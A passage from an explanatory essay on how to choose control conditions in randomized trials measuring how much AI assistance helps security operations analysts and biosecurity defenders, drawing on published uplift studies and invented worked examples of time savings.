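# Choosing the control condition in uplift trials of security and biosecurity defenders

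## How uplift trials work, and how defenders differ from attackers

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers give the system to one group, withhold it from another, set both groups the same work and compare the results. Uplift is the change that access causes, relative to whatever the second group had instead. AI developers and governments use these trials mainly to judge how much a model would help someone with bad intentions. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials and discussed 16 of their studies. Seven of those studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse by an attacker.

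The same method can measure how AI affects defenders' work. In computer security, defenders are the analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), who monitor an organisation's systems, sort alerts and investigate incidents, and the incident responders, who contain a break-in and repair the damage. In biosecurity, they include the staff at DNA synthesis companies who review suspicious orders, and the outbreak investigators who trace a disease's source and spread. Defenders already have a good deal of help, which makes it harder to decide what the comparison group should work with.

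### Random assignment and the meaning of uplift

Suppose a security operations center lets its analysts choose whether to use an AI assistant, and after three months the users are closing incidents faster than everyone else. The assistant may have helped, or the analysts who signed up may have already been faster. Random assignment removes the second explanation because chance decides who gets the assistant. Skill, experience and enthusiasm then tend to balance out across the groups, and the remaining imbalance shrinks as the groups grow. The people with the assistant form the treatment group, and the others form the control group. The control condition is the set of tools, information, training and rules that the control group works under.

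In statistical notation each person $i$ has two potential scores, $Y_i(1)$ with the assistant and $Y_i(0)$ without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person on the same task at the same time. Under random assignment, though, the control group's average is an unbiased estimate of what the treatment group would have scored without the assistant, so the difference

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

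estimates the average of $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$.

Most of the difficulty is in specifying what "without it" means. $Y_i(0)$ is a score under particular conditions, such as with a search engine, with a colleague on the phone, or with no help at all. If people solve 60% of a set of problems with an AI system, the uplift is 40 percentage points against a control group that solves 20% from memory, and 5 points against one that solves 55% with a good handbook. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use unless the control condition is reported with it.

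A case study with no control group provides neither figure. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used frontier models and coding agents to examine its own cloud systems, found misconfigurations and fixed weaknesses as a result. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the same faults the same engineers would have found in the same hours with their ordinary scanning tools.

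*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, says that the word "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, null or negative. Paskov and colleagues use the word for the whole class of studies but concede that it is a misnomer, because some trials find that AI access does not improve people's performance. This broad usage, which allows for zero or negative uplift, is more practical, since nobody designing a trial knows the sign of the effect in advance. The proposed standards also include a template for reporting a result, which covers the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the period, and the alternative that the control group had.

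### Two trials of would-be attackers

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first took the same four-hour course in using large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT). An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to LLMs and the web, and 76 to have access to the web alone. Both groups worked in the same equipped laboratory, with a list of objectives but no protocols or teacher.

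The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%), so the measured uplift is −1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded, and the researchers call the trial underpowered. In the cell culture task, where far more people succeeded, the AI group did better (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

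These percentages come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every participant in the group the statistician assigned them to. That includes 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, whom the researchers scored as non-completers. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions (at least 35), cell culture success was 79.7% against 62.5%, and that difference does pass the threshold (P = 0.025). But these participants partly selected themselves by attending, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups being compared were alike at the start.

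*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, which concerned hacking. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it at the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on challenges in network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Half had AI tools, and the other half were controls without them. The challenges formed three attack chains, each running from initial access to a completed operation. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and the uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were mostly statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among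 technical participants. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI helped people get started and keep going but helped them less after that.

Both results come from 2025 chatbots, so the figures are more dated than the trial designs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same hacking challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour with very little human guidance, for less than $20 in total. The retest had no control group, so it didn't measure uplift, but a repeat of the trial with such agents in the treatment group would probably not show such a small gain.

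### Why the control group gets the internet

Hong and colleagues designed their trial around a novice trying to learn laboratory skills with no outside help. Without AI, that novice would still have Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and online textbooks, so the control group had them too. Because the novice would have no mentor, the researchers blocked email and messaging apps for both groups and let participants read discussion forums but not post. This is an internet-only control, in which participants have web search and public pages but usually no AI tools. It fairly represents what a novice with few resources would have without AI.

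Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) build the same comparison into their definition of uplift in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They study plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and define uplift as what a model adds to a non-expert's ability over public tools alone. Their participants without the model therefore had a traditional search engine. A control group with no information source would make the model appear responsible for everything a quick search could have found, whereas a decision about releasing a model depends on what it adds to the information anyone can already read on the web.

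The weakness of this control is that the web changes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise the problem in an appendix on human uplift studies in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety evaluations of AI models. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and AI-written pages turn up among the results, so a control participant who never opens a chatbot may still read a good deal of AI output. If that output helps, the control group's score rises and the measured uplift falls, although the model under test is no worse. The appendix cites Anthropic's description of a control condition as "2023 level online resources", which is clear enough but hard to put into practice because that internet no longer exists. Blocking AI sites, as Hong and colleagues did on their devices and network, deals with chatbots and search summaries but not with ordinary web pages that contain AI-written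 text.

Contaminated search results are a nuisance within a design that suits its question. With defenders the question itself is different.

### What defenders already have

A SOC analyst in the internet-only group has to investigate incidents without most of the evidence. An analyst who receives an alert about a strange login will normally search the organisation's own logs through a licensed platform, check what the laptop has been doing, look up the account holder, follow a written procedure for that type of alert, and perhaps ask the colleague who handled the last one. A search engine replaces almost none of this. The logs, for example, are not on the web.

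Biosecurity defenders work in much the same way, but with different tools and information. A reviewer of DNA orders starts with the output of screening software, which compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and can consult the customer's records and the company's rules on when to refuse. Outbreak investigators use patient interviews, laboratory results and surveillance records, much of which is confidential, and they seldom work alone.

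Defenders also differ from attackers in their training. Hong and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, excluded people who knew too much, while a trial of defenders recruits people because they know the work. RAND's figures of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants suggest that the gain may shrink as skill grows. This evidence is thin, because the estimates are imprecise and a technical participant in a hacking exercise is not a working SOC analyst. Aguirre and colleagues themselves call it limited. The gain could also grow with skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask an LLM sharper questions and notice when its answer is wrong, which their novices often could not do. A trial designer therefore cannot assume that defenders will gain either more or less than novices.

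A research protocol can easily exclude colleagues, who are part of how specialists normally work, without anyone noticing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that people solve at a computer. The trial was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. That rule is reasonable for testing what one specialist knows, but specialists can usually consult colleagues at work, so the finding holds only for experts working alone.

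McCaslin and colleagues describe how a human comparison group given too little time, too few tools or too weak an incentive scores artificially low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a trial about attackers this error at least encourages caution, but in a trial about defenders it encourages complacency, because it makes an organisation overestimate how well its new assistant protects it. Some attackers also have less to lose from failures than defenders do, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI in cyber offence and defence.

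The natural alternative is a usual-tools control, in which the control group has the tools, data, procedures and colleagues that defenders have in their jobs. Its opposite is a stripped control, which lacks tools that its members would normally use. An internet-only control is severely stripped for SOC analysts, though not for novices at home with a browser. Paskov and colleagues class a control that fails to represent the relevant alternative as a threat to construct validity, the match between what a study sets up and what it claims to be about. Random assignment doesn't protect against this threat, because it makes the two groups alike without making the control group's working conditions realistic.

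A usual-tools control takes more work to set up than a browser and a block list, and its participants are scarcer. A member of the laboratory trial's team, writing for METR, which evaluates AI systems, expects future misuse trials with expert teams to be substantially harder than the one with novices, partly because experts are harder to recruit. Researchers who want to borrow experienced analysts from a working SOC face the same recruitment problem.

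### Two opposite errors

Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that analysts classify the following shares of incidents correctly, depending on what they have to work with:

| Working conditions | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Web only | 50% | 65% |
| Usual tools, data, procedures and colleagues | 75% | 80% |

In the job as it is, the assistant adds 5 percentage points (80 − 75). A trial can miss that figure in two directions.

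A control that is too weak inflates the measured gain. If the treatment group scores 80 with the assistant and its usual tools, and the control group scores 50 with only the web, the measured gain is 80 − 50 = 30 points. Of those, 25 come from logs, procedures and colleagues that the organisation already had. A team can make this mistake by copying the internet-only design from a trial of attackers, or by comparing analysts who use a product connected to company data with analysts who have lost their usual access to that data.

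The gain shrinks when the assistant replaces the usual tools instead of being added to them. If the treatment group has the assistant and the web while the control group keeps its normal working conditions, the measured effect is 65 − 75 = −10 points, and a mildly useful assistant appears harmful. Confidentiality rules can cause this unintentionally. Researchers who aren't allowed to connect the AI system to private records may give the treatment group a chatbot in an otherwise empty workspace.

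Removing the tools from both groups gives a gain of 65 − 50 = 15 points, three times the true gain, because the assistant partly makes up for tools that analysts have in their real jobs. Removing tools can also understate the benefit. An assistant that mainly drafts searches of the organisation's logs will show no benefit in a trial without logs, even if it saves hours on the job. All of these trials could be biased even with flawless random assignment, and a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 30, −10 or 15 without bringing the estimate closer to the true gain of 5.

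## Deriving the control condition from the decision the trial informs

Each of those biased designs puts at least one group under working conditions that nobody would face, whatever the decision. Analysts keep their logs whether or not their SOC buys a new assistant, for example. The control group should have whatever defenders would work with if the assistant were rejected, so the designer has to establish which decision the trial informs before choosing that group's tools.

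### From the decision to the control

The procedure has three steps:

1. Name the decision: who will make it, what the options are and what period it covers.
2. Name what defenders would use during that period if the decision went the other way. This includes their tools, data, written procedures and colleagues, and any AI they would still have.
3. Give the control group exactly that. Give the treatment group what defenders would have if the decision went ahead, which is usually the same list with the assistant added.

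These steps define the target comparison, which is the exact difference the trial should estimate. It specifies the people, the tasks, the assistant and the alternative. For one company, it might be the difference in the time its first-line analysts spend on suspicious login alerts when they use assistant X alongside their current tools rather than those tools alone.

Step 2 concerns the future, so it is easy to get wrong by describing the present. If the company will give all its staff a general chatbot next quarter, the analysts will have it whether or not the SOC buys the specialised assistant. The control group should therefore have it too, even if no analyst uses one today.

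Health researchers arrived at much the same rule after years of arguing about controls. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009), in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials*, found little agreement on how to build controls for trials of psychological treatments. They warned that a result can depend as much on the choice of control as on the treatment. An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health later recommended choosing the comparator that best serves the trial's primary purpose, while also weighing its limitations and the barriers to using it (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions*). A follow-up framework, *Purpose-guided trial design in health-related behavioral intervention research*, proposes settling disputes over comparators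 by matching the control to the trial's purpose.

If confidentiality rules keep live logs out of a security trial, the designer can use the nearest feasible substitute, such as a replica with realistic records, and state which way the substitution probably biases the result.

It also helps to ask the decision-maker about the control before the trial starts. *Early technology review* describes a panel that advises companies on evidence for new medical technologies. In one case the panel told a company to change its comparator to something closer to current practice, which prevented a trial whose results would have been irrelevant to health professionals and payers.

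### One alert, five sets of tools

An invented example shows how far the choice can move a result. Suppose that an analyst needs the following times to investigate one alert, always to the same standard of accuracy:

| What the analyst has | Minutes per alert | Apparent saving if this is the control |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 60 | 67% |
| The internet | 50 | 60% |
| Usual tools | 30 | 33% |
| Usual tools and a public chatbot | 24 | 17% |
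| Usual tools and the tested assistant | 20 | – |

The saving is the difference in time divided by the control group's time, so the usual-tools control gives (30 − 20) / 30 = 33%. The assistant is equally good in every row. The four possible controls differ in how much they help the analyst, and the more help a control gives, the less the assistant can add.

The relevant figure for a purchase is 33% if the SOC's analysts have no chatbot and won't get one, and 17% if they already use a public chatbot. Say the team handles 1,000 alerts a month and the assistant costs as much per month as 100 hours of analysts' time. In the first case it saves 10 minutes per alert, or 167 hours a month, which is more than it costs. In the second it saves 4 minutes per alert, or 67 hours a month, which is less. The internet-only control would give an apparent saving of 500 hours a month, so the assistant would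 look worth buying even at almost five times its price.

The opposite error would understate the saving. Suppose an analyst with the internet and the assistant, but no access to the company's own systems, takes 26 minutes, while colleagues with their usual tools take 30. The assistant would seem to save only 13%, and the SOC might reject a product that would have saved 33%.

Some SOC analysts already have a chatbot alongside their other tools. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) describes a ten-month trial at the security firm eSentire in which 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly on routine matters such as interpreting technical data. So a trial designer should find out what the participating analysts already use, rather than assume that their usual tools include no AI.

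A trial can also include several control conditions at once. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes that the same analyst work through matched tasks with hand-written log queries, fixed query templates, plain AI and the new tool. This design would show how much of the gain comes from the new tool and how much templates or plain AI would have delivered, but it has not yet produced results. Extra conditions also take up analysts' time, so a trial with few participants should assign most of them to the comparison that the decision depends on.

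### Four decisions and their controls

The same assistant can need a different control for each decision:

| Decision | What defenders use if it goes the other way | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| A SOC considers buying an assistant | What the SOC already has | Usual tools, plus any AI the analysts already use |
| A laboratory considers releasing a model | Their usual tools and the models already on the market | Usual tools plus the best available models |
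| A laboratory considers giving vetted defenders special access | Their usual tools and the public version | Usual tools plus the public version |
| A government judges the balance of offence and defence | Depends on the policy it is considering | A separate control for each side, derived from the policy |

**The purchase decision** is the simplest case, and published trials come close to it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles. The treatment group used a commercial assistant, Dropzone AI, while the control group investigated the same alerts with two widely used security products, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. That comparison suits a SOC that owns those products and has no chatbot. It would overstate the gain for a SOC whose analysts already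 use a chatbot that does some of the same work.

A buyer needs to know which tools the control group had, not only that it had "no AI". In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested a Microsoft product that helps administrators manage the rules on who may log in to what. They randomly assigned 162 administrators to work with or without the agent, and reported that it raised accuracy by 48% and cut completion time by 43%. Their summary calls the control "no agent", which doesn't specify the tools those administrators had. Another organisation can apply the percentages to itself only if its administrators would otherwise work with roughly the same tools as that control group.

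A SOC that doesn't buy the assistant may not carry on as before. If it has already decided to buy one of two assistants, the control is the other product. If it would spend the same money on another analyst, the control is a team with one more analyst and no assistant.

**A release decision** has to account for the AI that defenders can already get. If the laboratory holds its model back, they will keep using its previous model and its competitors' models. Comparing the new model with a control group that has no AI would therefore count what those models already do as part of the new model's benefit. In the ladder, the relevant saving is 17% rather than 33%, assuming the public chatbot is the best model available. If a competitor will probably release a comparable model within two months, most of the gain from this release lasts only two months.

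If each model is compared only with the last one, a large overall change can go unnoticed because the reference point moves a little each time. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of six successive models cuts the time per alert by 10%, every trial shows a small gain, but the time falls to 0.9⁶ = 53% of its original value. A laboratory can guard against this by reporting the total change from a fixed starting point beside the gain over current models.

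**Special access** means offering vetted defenders a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Without it, they would have the public version, so the control condition should provide that version. The participants should be people who would pass the vetting, since the decision affects no other defenders. But a defender trial covers only half of this decision. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which examines ways to give defenders better access to AI than attackers, points out that many capabilities help both. For example, an AI system that tests a network for weaknesses helps its owner fix them and an intruder exploit them. Developers planning special access should therefore evaluate both uses. For attackers, the target comparison is between the special-access model, which could leak, and the public version.

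**The government's question** needs narrowing first, because judging whether AI helps attackers or defenders more isn't yet a choice between two courses of action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves that question open and notes that the answer depends partly on choices about access, research funding and deployment standards. Those choices can supply the alternatives to compare. For example, a government might be considering whether to restrict a model for everyone, or whether to subsidise it for hospitals.

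Minutes saved per alert won't settle either choice, because AI can also change the number of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures that change as

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{AI}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{baseline}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

where the baseline is the situation without AI. The ratio can fall below 1, as it did for one espionage scenario in the modelling. For an invented case, let the number of attackers rise from 100 to 120 and the attempts by each from 10 to 15. The volume uplift is 1,800 / 1,000 = 1.8.

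Now take a SOC with 400 analyst hours to spend, and assume for simplicity that each attempt produces one alert. At 30 minutes each the analysts can investigate 800 alerts, and at 20 minutes they can investigate 1,200. The share they get through depends on who has the model:

| Who has the model | Alerts | Investigated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Attackers only | 1,800 | 800 | 44% |
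| Attackers and defenders | 1,800 | 1,200 | 67% |

If the government is choosing between a restriction that keeps the model from everyone and a general release, it should compare 80% with 67%, and release makes defence worse. If attackers already have the model and the government is deciding whether to subsidise it for defenders, it should compare 44% with 67%, and the subsidy helps a great deal. In both cases, the assistant saves defenders a third of their time. A trial can measure that saving, but the government has to get the number of attacks from somewhere else.

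The middle row is a realistic possibility for some organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) concerns organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, and observes that more vulnerabilities exist than attackers can exploit. If that is right, attackers who save time can spend it on targets they used to ignore. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard methods for assuring the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face. A government therefore can't assume that every defender who could have the assistant would use it.

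### What researchers use as controls

Practice is much less orderly than this procedure. The 16 experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described controls that ranged from basic internet search or non-AI software to alternative software systems and help from human experts. One reason for the variety is that language models don't replace a single earlier tool, but are added to whatever people already use, much of which is already partly automated. As one expert said of any control group's technology, "it's always relative to something". The expert cited research on Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a programmer without Copilot still has some automated help.

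Published results are therefore hard to compare. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine public evaluations of AI assistance with harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and the table gives no effect size for four. Gupta and colleagues compiled a similar table for CBRN risks, in which some studies report a ratio, some a significance test and some only a count of passes and failures.

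Paskov and colleagues separate two terms that researchers often mix up. A control is the comparison group inside a study, which researchers use to identify the AI's effect. A baseline is a reference point for comparing effect sizes across studies or over time. In the ladder, a laboratory might run a trial whose control group has usual tools and a public chatbot and takes 24 minutes. It might also cite a baseline of 30 minutes, the time analysts needed before chatbots existed. Citing both is useful, but the 33% saving against the baseline doesn't come from a randomized comparison, and different analysts may have produced the older figure on different alerts.

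Several of the experts wanted clearer conventions. Researchers would state which earlier technology or workflow the AI displaces and, where feasible, use standard bundles of controls and baselines for common settings, such as academic research and professional services. A SOC bundle might contain a log platform, endpoint records, written procedures and a named chatbot. Two trials that used it would at least give their control groups the same resources, and readers would not have to reconstruct the details from a methods section.

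Medical trials that use "usual care" as the control give some reason for caution, because usual care for the same condition differs between practitioners, between sites and over time (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024, *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*). Standardising it addresses some of the resulting problems but can make the trial less representative of everyday practice.

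SOCs have the same difficulty. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports about fourteen months of fieldwork in a university SOC staffed mainly by students. The analysts sorted alerts by combining formal procedures with local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. A standard bundle can include the procedures but not the local knowledge, such as the fact that a particular professor always logs in from abroad in August. When a SOC is deciding on a purchase, its own working conditions are therefore a better control than any bundle. A bundle is more useful to a laboratory or government that wants a result for many SOCs, or as an extra group that allows comparison between trials.

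### Naming the alternative in the report

A good control is of little use to readers who cannot tell what it was. The reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is a single sentence with blanks, one of them for the control group's alternative. Filled in for the ladder, with an invented confidence interval and period, it would read roughly as follows:

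> Over four weeks, assigning first-line SOC analysts the assistant in addition to their usual tools reduced the average time they spent investigating each login alert by 4 minutes (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), compared with usual tools and a public chatbot. Applying this result to other alerts or other SOCs would require more evidence.

An author who has written "the assistant cuts investigation time by 17%" has to add "compared with the chatbot" to complete this sentence. Under the guidelines, a claim that won't fit the form is likely to be an overreach. Researchers are also expected to justify their choice of control (no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice) and to pick one main outcome in advance that matches the decision. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves trials.

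An author can technically comply with the template by filling the blank with "no AI." Recommendations from stroke research mostly close this loophole. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials* advises researchers to describe the planned control in the protocol, then report what the control group actually received and how far that departed from the plan. It also recommends documenting the local system of care, so that readers elsewhere can judge how similar their own is. In a SOC trial, this would mean listing the products and versions, the data the analysts could search, the procedures, the colleagues they could consult and the AI features that stayed switched on. The report should also mention departures from the plan, such as a two-day outage of the log platform.

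### Whether attackers and defenders should have the same control

People who want to know whether AI favours attack or defence would like to compare uplift trials of attackers with those of defenders. One view is that both should use the same control, such as the internet alone, because otherwise a difference between the results could come from the controls and not from the AI. The other view is that each side's control should be what that side would realistically use without the AI.

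Attackers also have tools already, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the ones they use to choose victims. AI might help attackers find vulnerable and lucrative targets, but they can already send phishing messages in bulk, release a worm and see where it gets in, or scan widely with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It isn't clear how much AI would improve on these methods. An internet-only control leaves out a skilled attacker's existing methods, just as it leaves out an analyst's logs.

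Some invented times, with the defender's figures taken from the ladder, put the two views to the test:

| Working conditions | Attacker: minutes per target | Defender: minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 100 | 50 |
| Internet and model | 45 | 26 |
| Usual tools | 50 | 30 |
| Usual tools and model | 40 | 20 |

When the control for both sides is the internet alone, the model cuts the attacker's time by 55% and the defender's by 48%, so it seems to favour attack. When the control is each side's usual tools, the model cuts the attacker's time by 20% and the defender's by 33%, so it seems to favour defence. The internet control is the same for both sides, but it takes more away from the attacker, whose usual tools halve the time, than from the defender, whose tools cut it by 40%. It may take nothing away from a novice attacker.

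Separate controls are better for a decision about release or access, because the 20% and the 33% describe what would change in the world. The shared control measures only how well a model makes up for missing tools, which can be worth tracking across models as a baseline.

The drawback of separate controls is that they leave researchers more discretion, because a typical attacker's toolkit is harder to observe than a SOC's. A team that assumes a very good toolkit, with which the attacker needs only 42 minutes, will report a saving of 5% where another team reports 20%. A laboratory that wants to release its model has an interest in assuming the better toolkit. Researchers can limit this discretion by fixing the toolkit before the trial, having outsiders review it, and reporting the result for a weaker toolkit as well.

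Vaccaro and colleagues instead propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it. They argue that this ratio can be compared across tasks, domains and studies because it has no units. Their human-only group keeps the search engines, documentation and other resources typically available to it, which is close to a usual-tools control. But the ratio still depends on the control. If performance is the number of alerts per hour, the assistant in the ladder scores 3.0, 2.5, 1.5 or 1.2 depending on the rung.

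A stripped control can even make the ratio infinite, because analysts who have lost access to their logs will score zero on a question that only the logs can answer. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given someone a wholly new ability, but here the zero would come from removing the logs.

An attacker trial and a defender trial can reasonably stand side by side when they meet these conditions:

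- Both controls answer the same "what if not", such as what each side would use if the laboratory did not release the model.
- Both trials test the same version of the model, at about the same time, with the same rival AI available.
- The outcomes convert into something common, such as the number of successful intrusions. A fifth off an attacker's time and a third off an analyst's time are not amounts of the same thing.

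The RAND trial of attackers and the Dropzone trial of SOC staff fail these conditions, although both are recent and had about 150 participants. In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues looked at whether people with general AI tools could complete attacks. The Dropzone trial timed and scored investigations done with a commercial product. Subtracting one result from the other would therefore give a meaningless number.

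Two defender trials with different controls are easier to compare if someone has measured the difference between the controls. Suppose one trial finds that assistant A makes analysts 2.5 times as fast as the internet alone, and another finds that assistant B makes them 1.5 times as fast as their usual tools. If the usual tools make analysts 50 / 30 = 1.67 times as fast as the internet alone, then A makes them 2.5 / 1.67 = 1.5 times as fast as the usual tools, the same as B. This calculation works only if the analysts, alerts and scoring are similar in all three comparisons.

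Medical reviewers make indirect comparisons of this kind in network meta-analyses, and they are careful about which controls they treat as the same. The protocol *Effective maNagement of depression among patients witH cANCEr (ENHANCE)* sorts comparison groups into three categories because earlier work found that different types of group are not equivalent and can change the effect size. If a trial's comparison group is unclear, the reviewers will ask its authors. If it remains unclear, they will put the trial in a separate category or exclude it from the analysis.

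## Giving the control group the security tools analysts already use

Setting up a usual-tools control is harder than specifying one in a protocol. An analyst may use dozens of tools, some of which exist in only one organisation, and much of what makes them useful is knowledge that staff haven't written down.

### What an analyst has before any assistant arrives

Many SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, Tier 1 analysts do the initial sorting, Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that need more work, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for intruders. They rely on much the same kinds of help, in different proportions:

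| Resource | What the analyst uses it for |
|---|---|
| Log search, through a security information and event management (SIEM) platform | Searching records from across the network |
| Endpoint detection and response (EDR) console | Seeing what ran on a laptop or server, and containing the machine |
| Automated playbooks | Running fixed steps for routine events such as phishing |
| Threat intelligence | Checking the reputation of an internet address or file, and reading how particular attackers work |
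| Asset and identity records | Tracing a network address to a device and its owner |
| Scripts and utilities | Decoding disguised text, looking up detection rules, reusing colleagues' log queries |
| Ticketing system | Reading the alert and filing the report |
| Senior colleagues | Asking what is normal here, and when to escalate |

One alert can involve most of these. In the university SOC that *It is Not Yet Another Tool* studied, an analyst with a suspicious outside address checks its reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device held that machine's network address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Each system has its own login and query format. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time on judgement. An assistant that does the copying could save a lot of time in that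 SOC, but it would save much less where a playbook already runs the same lookups, so a trial that leaves out the playbook will overstate the gain there.

A control group with only a log platform would also lack endpoint detection and response (EDR), which many SOCs rely on heavily. In the 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, endpoint alerts (86%) prompted day-to-day responses more often than SIEM alerts (78%), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. SANS (2025) found that SOCs trusted EDR more than any other tool and were least satisfied with AI and machine learning.

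Tools built in-house are easy to leave out of the control condition because they don't appear in purchasing records. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes researchers who joined a SOC and built tools with its analysts, including a query builder that drew on a growing database of the team's shared experience. The analysts were still using the tools when the researchers checked back later.

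Local knowledge is harder still to reproduce. The university researchers built an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. It labeled 40 of 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule for connections through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a private computer reachable from the internet. University students set up such tunnels all the time, though one might be alarming at a company. The analysts knew students did this, but the assistant's tools had no record of it. A trial set in a fictional company removes this kind of knowledge from both groups, unless the designer puts it in a briefing sheet or has a senior colleague available to answer questions.

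### Reproducing the tools in a trial

The work can be organised as a tool audit in six steps:

1. Observe real shifts and record what analysts open for each alert.
2. List the tools by the share of cases in which analysts use them.
3. Decide which tools to include, and write down the reason for each omission.
4. Load realistic data.
5. Check that control participants reach their normal speed.
6. Publish the list.

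Watching analysts work matters because they take different routes to the same conclusion. In the university SOC, some checked every outside address before they looked at the internal logs. Others identified the device first and skipped the remaining checks if the traffic had an innocent explanation. Two doctoral students learned this by training as Tier 1 analysts and working regular shifts. A trial team doesn't need to stay for 14 months as they did, but it should watch several analysts on several shifts.

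The share of cases is a good way to start the list, but a poor way to finish it, because a tool that analysts seldom open may save a great deal of time when they do. The designer can estimate that time from outages, or by asking a few analysts to work some alerts without the tool. Here are invented results for a SOC whose analysts take 30 minutes per alert:

| Resource | Share of alerts | Extra minutes without it | Average loss per alert |
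|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | 90% | 12 | 10.8 |
| Reputation services | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| EDR console | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |
| Device-owner lookup | 50% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Senior colleague | 10% | 20 | 2.0 |
| Malware sandbox | 4% | 10 | 0.4 |

Analysts consult a senior colleague on only one alert in ten and use the owner lookup on half of all alerts, but losing the colleague adds as much time as losing the lookup. If the budget can't cover everything, trial designers should drop the sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files, before they drop the colleague.

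An omission biases the measured saving only if it affects the two groups differently. If a missing tool adds $c$ minutes per alert in the control group and $t$ minutes in the treatment group, then

$$\text{measured saving} = \text{true saving} + (c - t)$$

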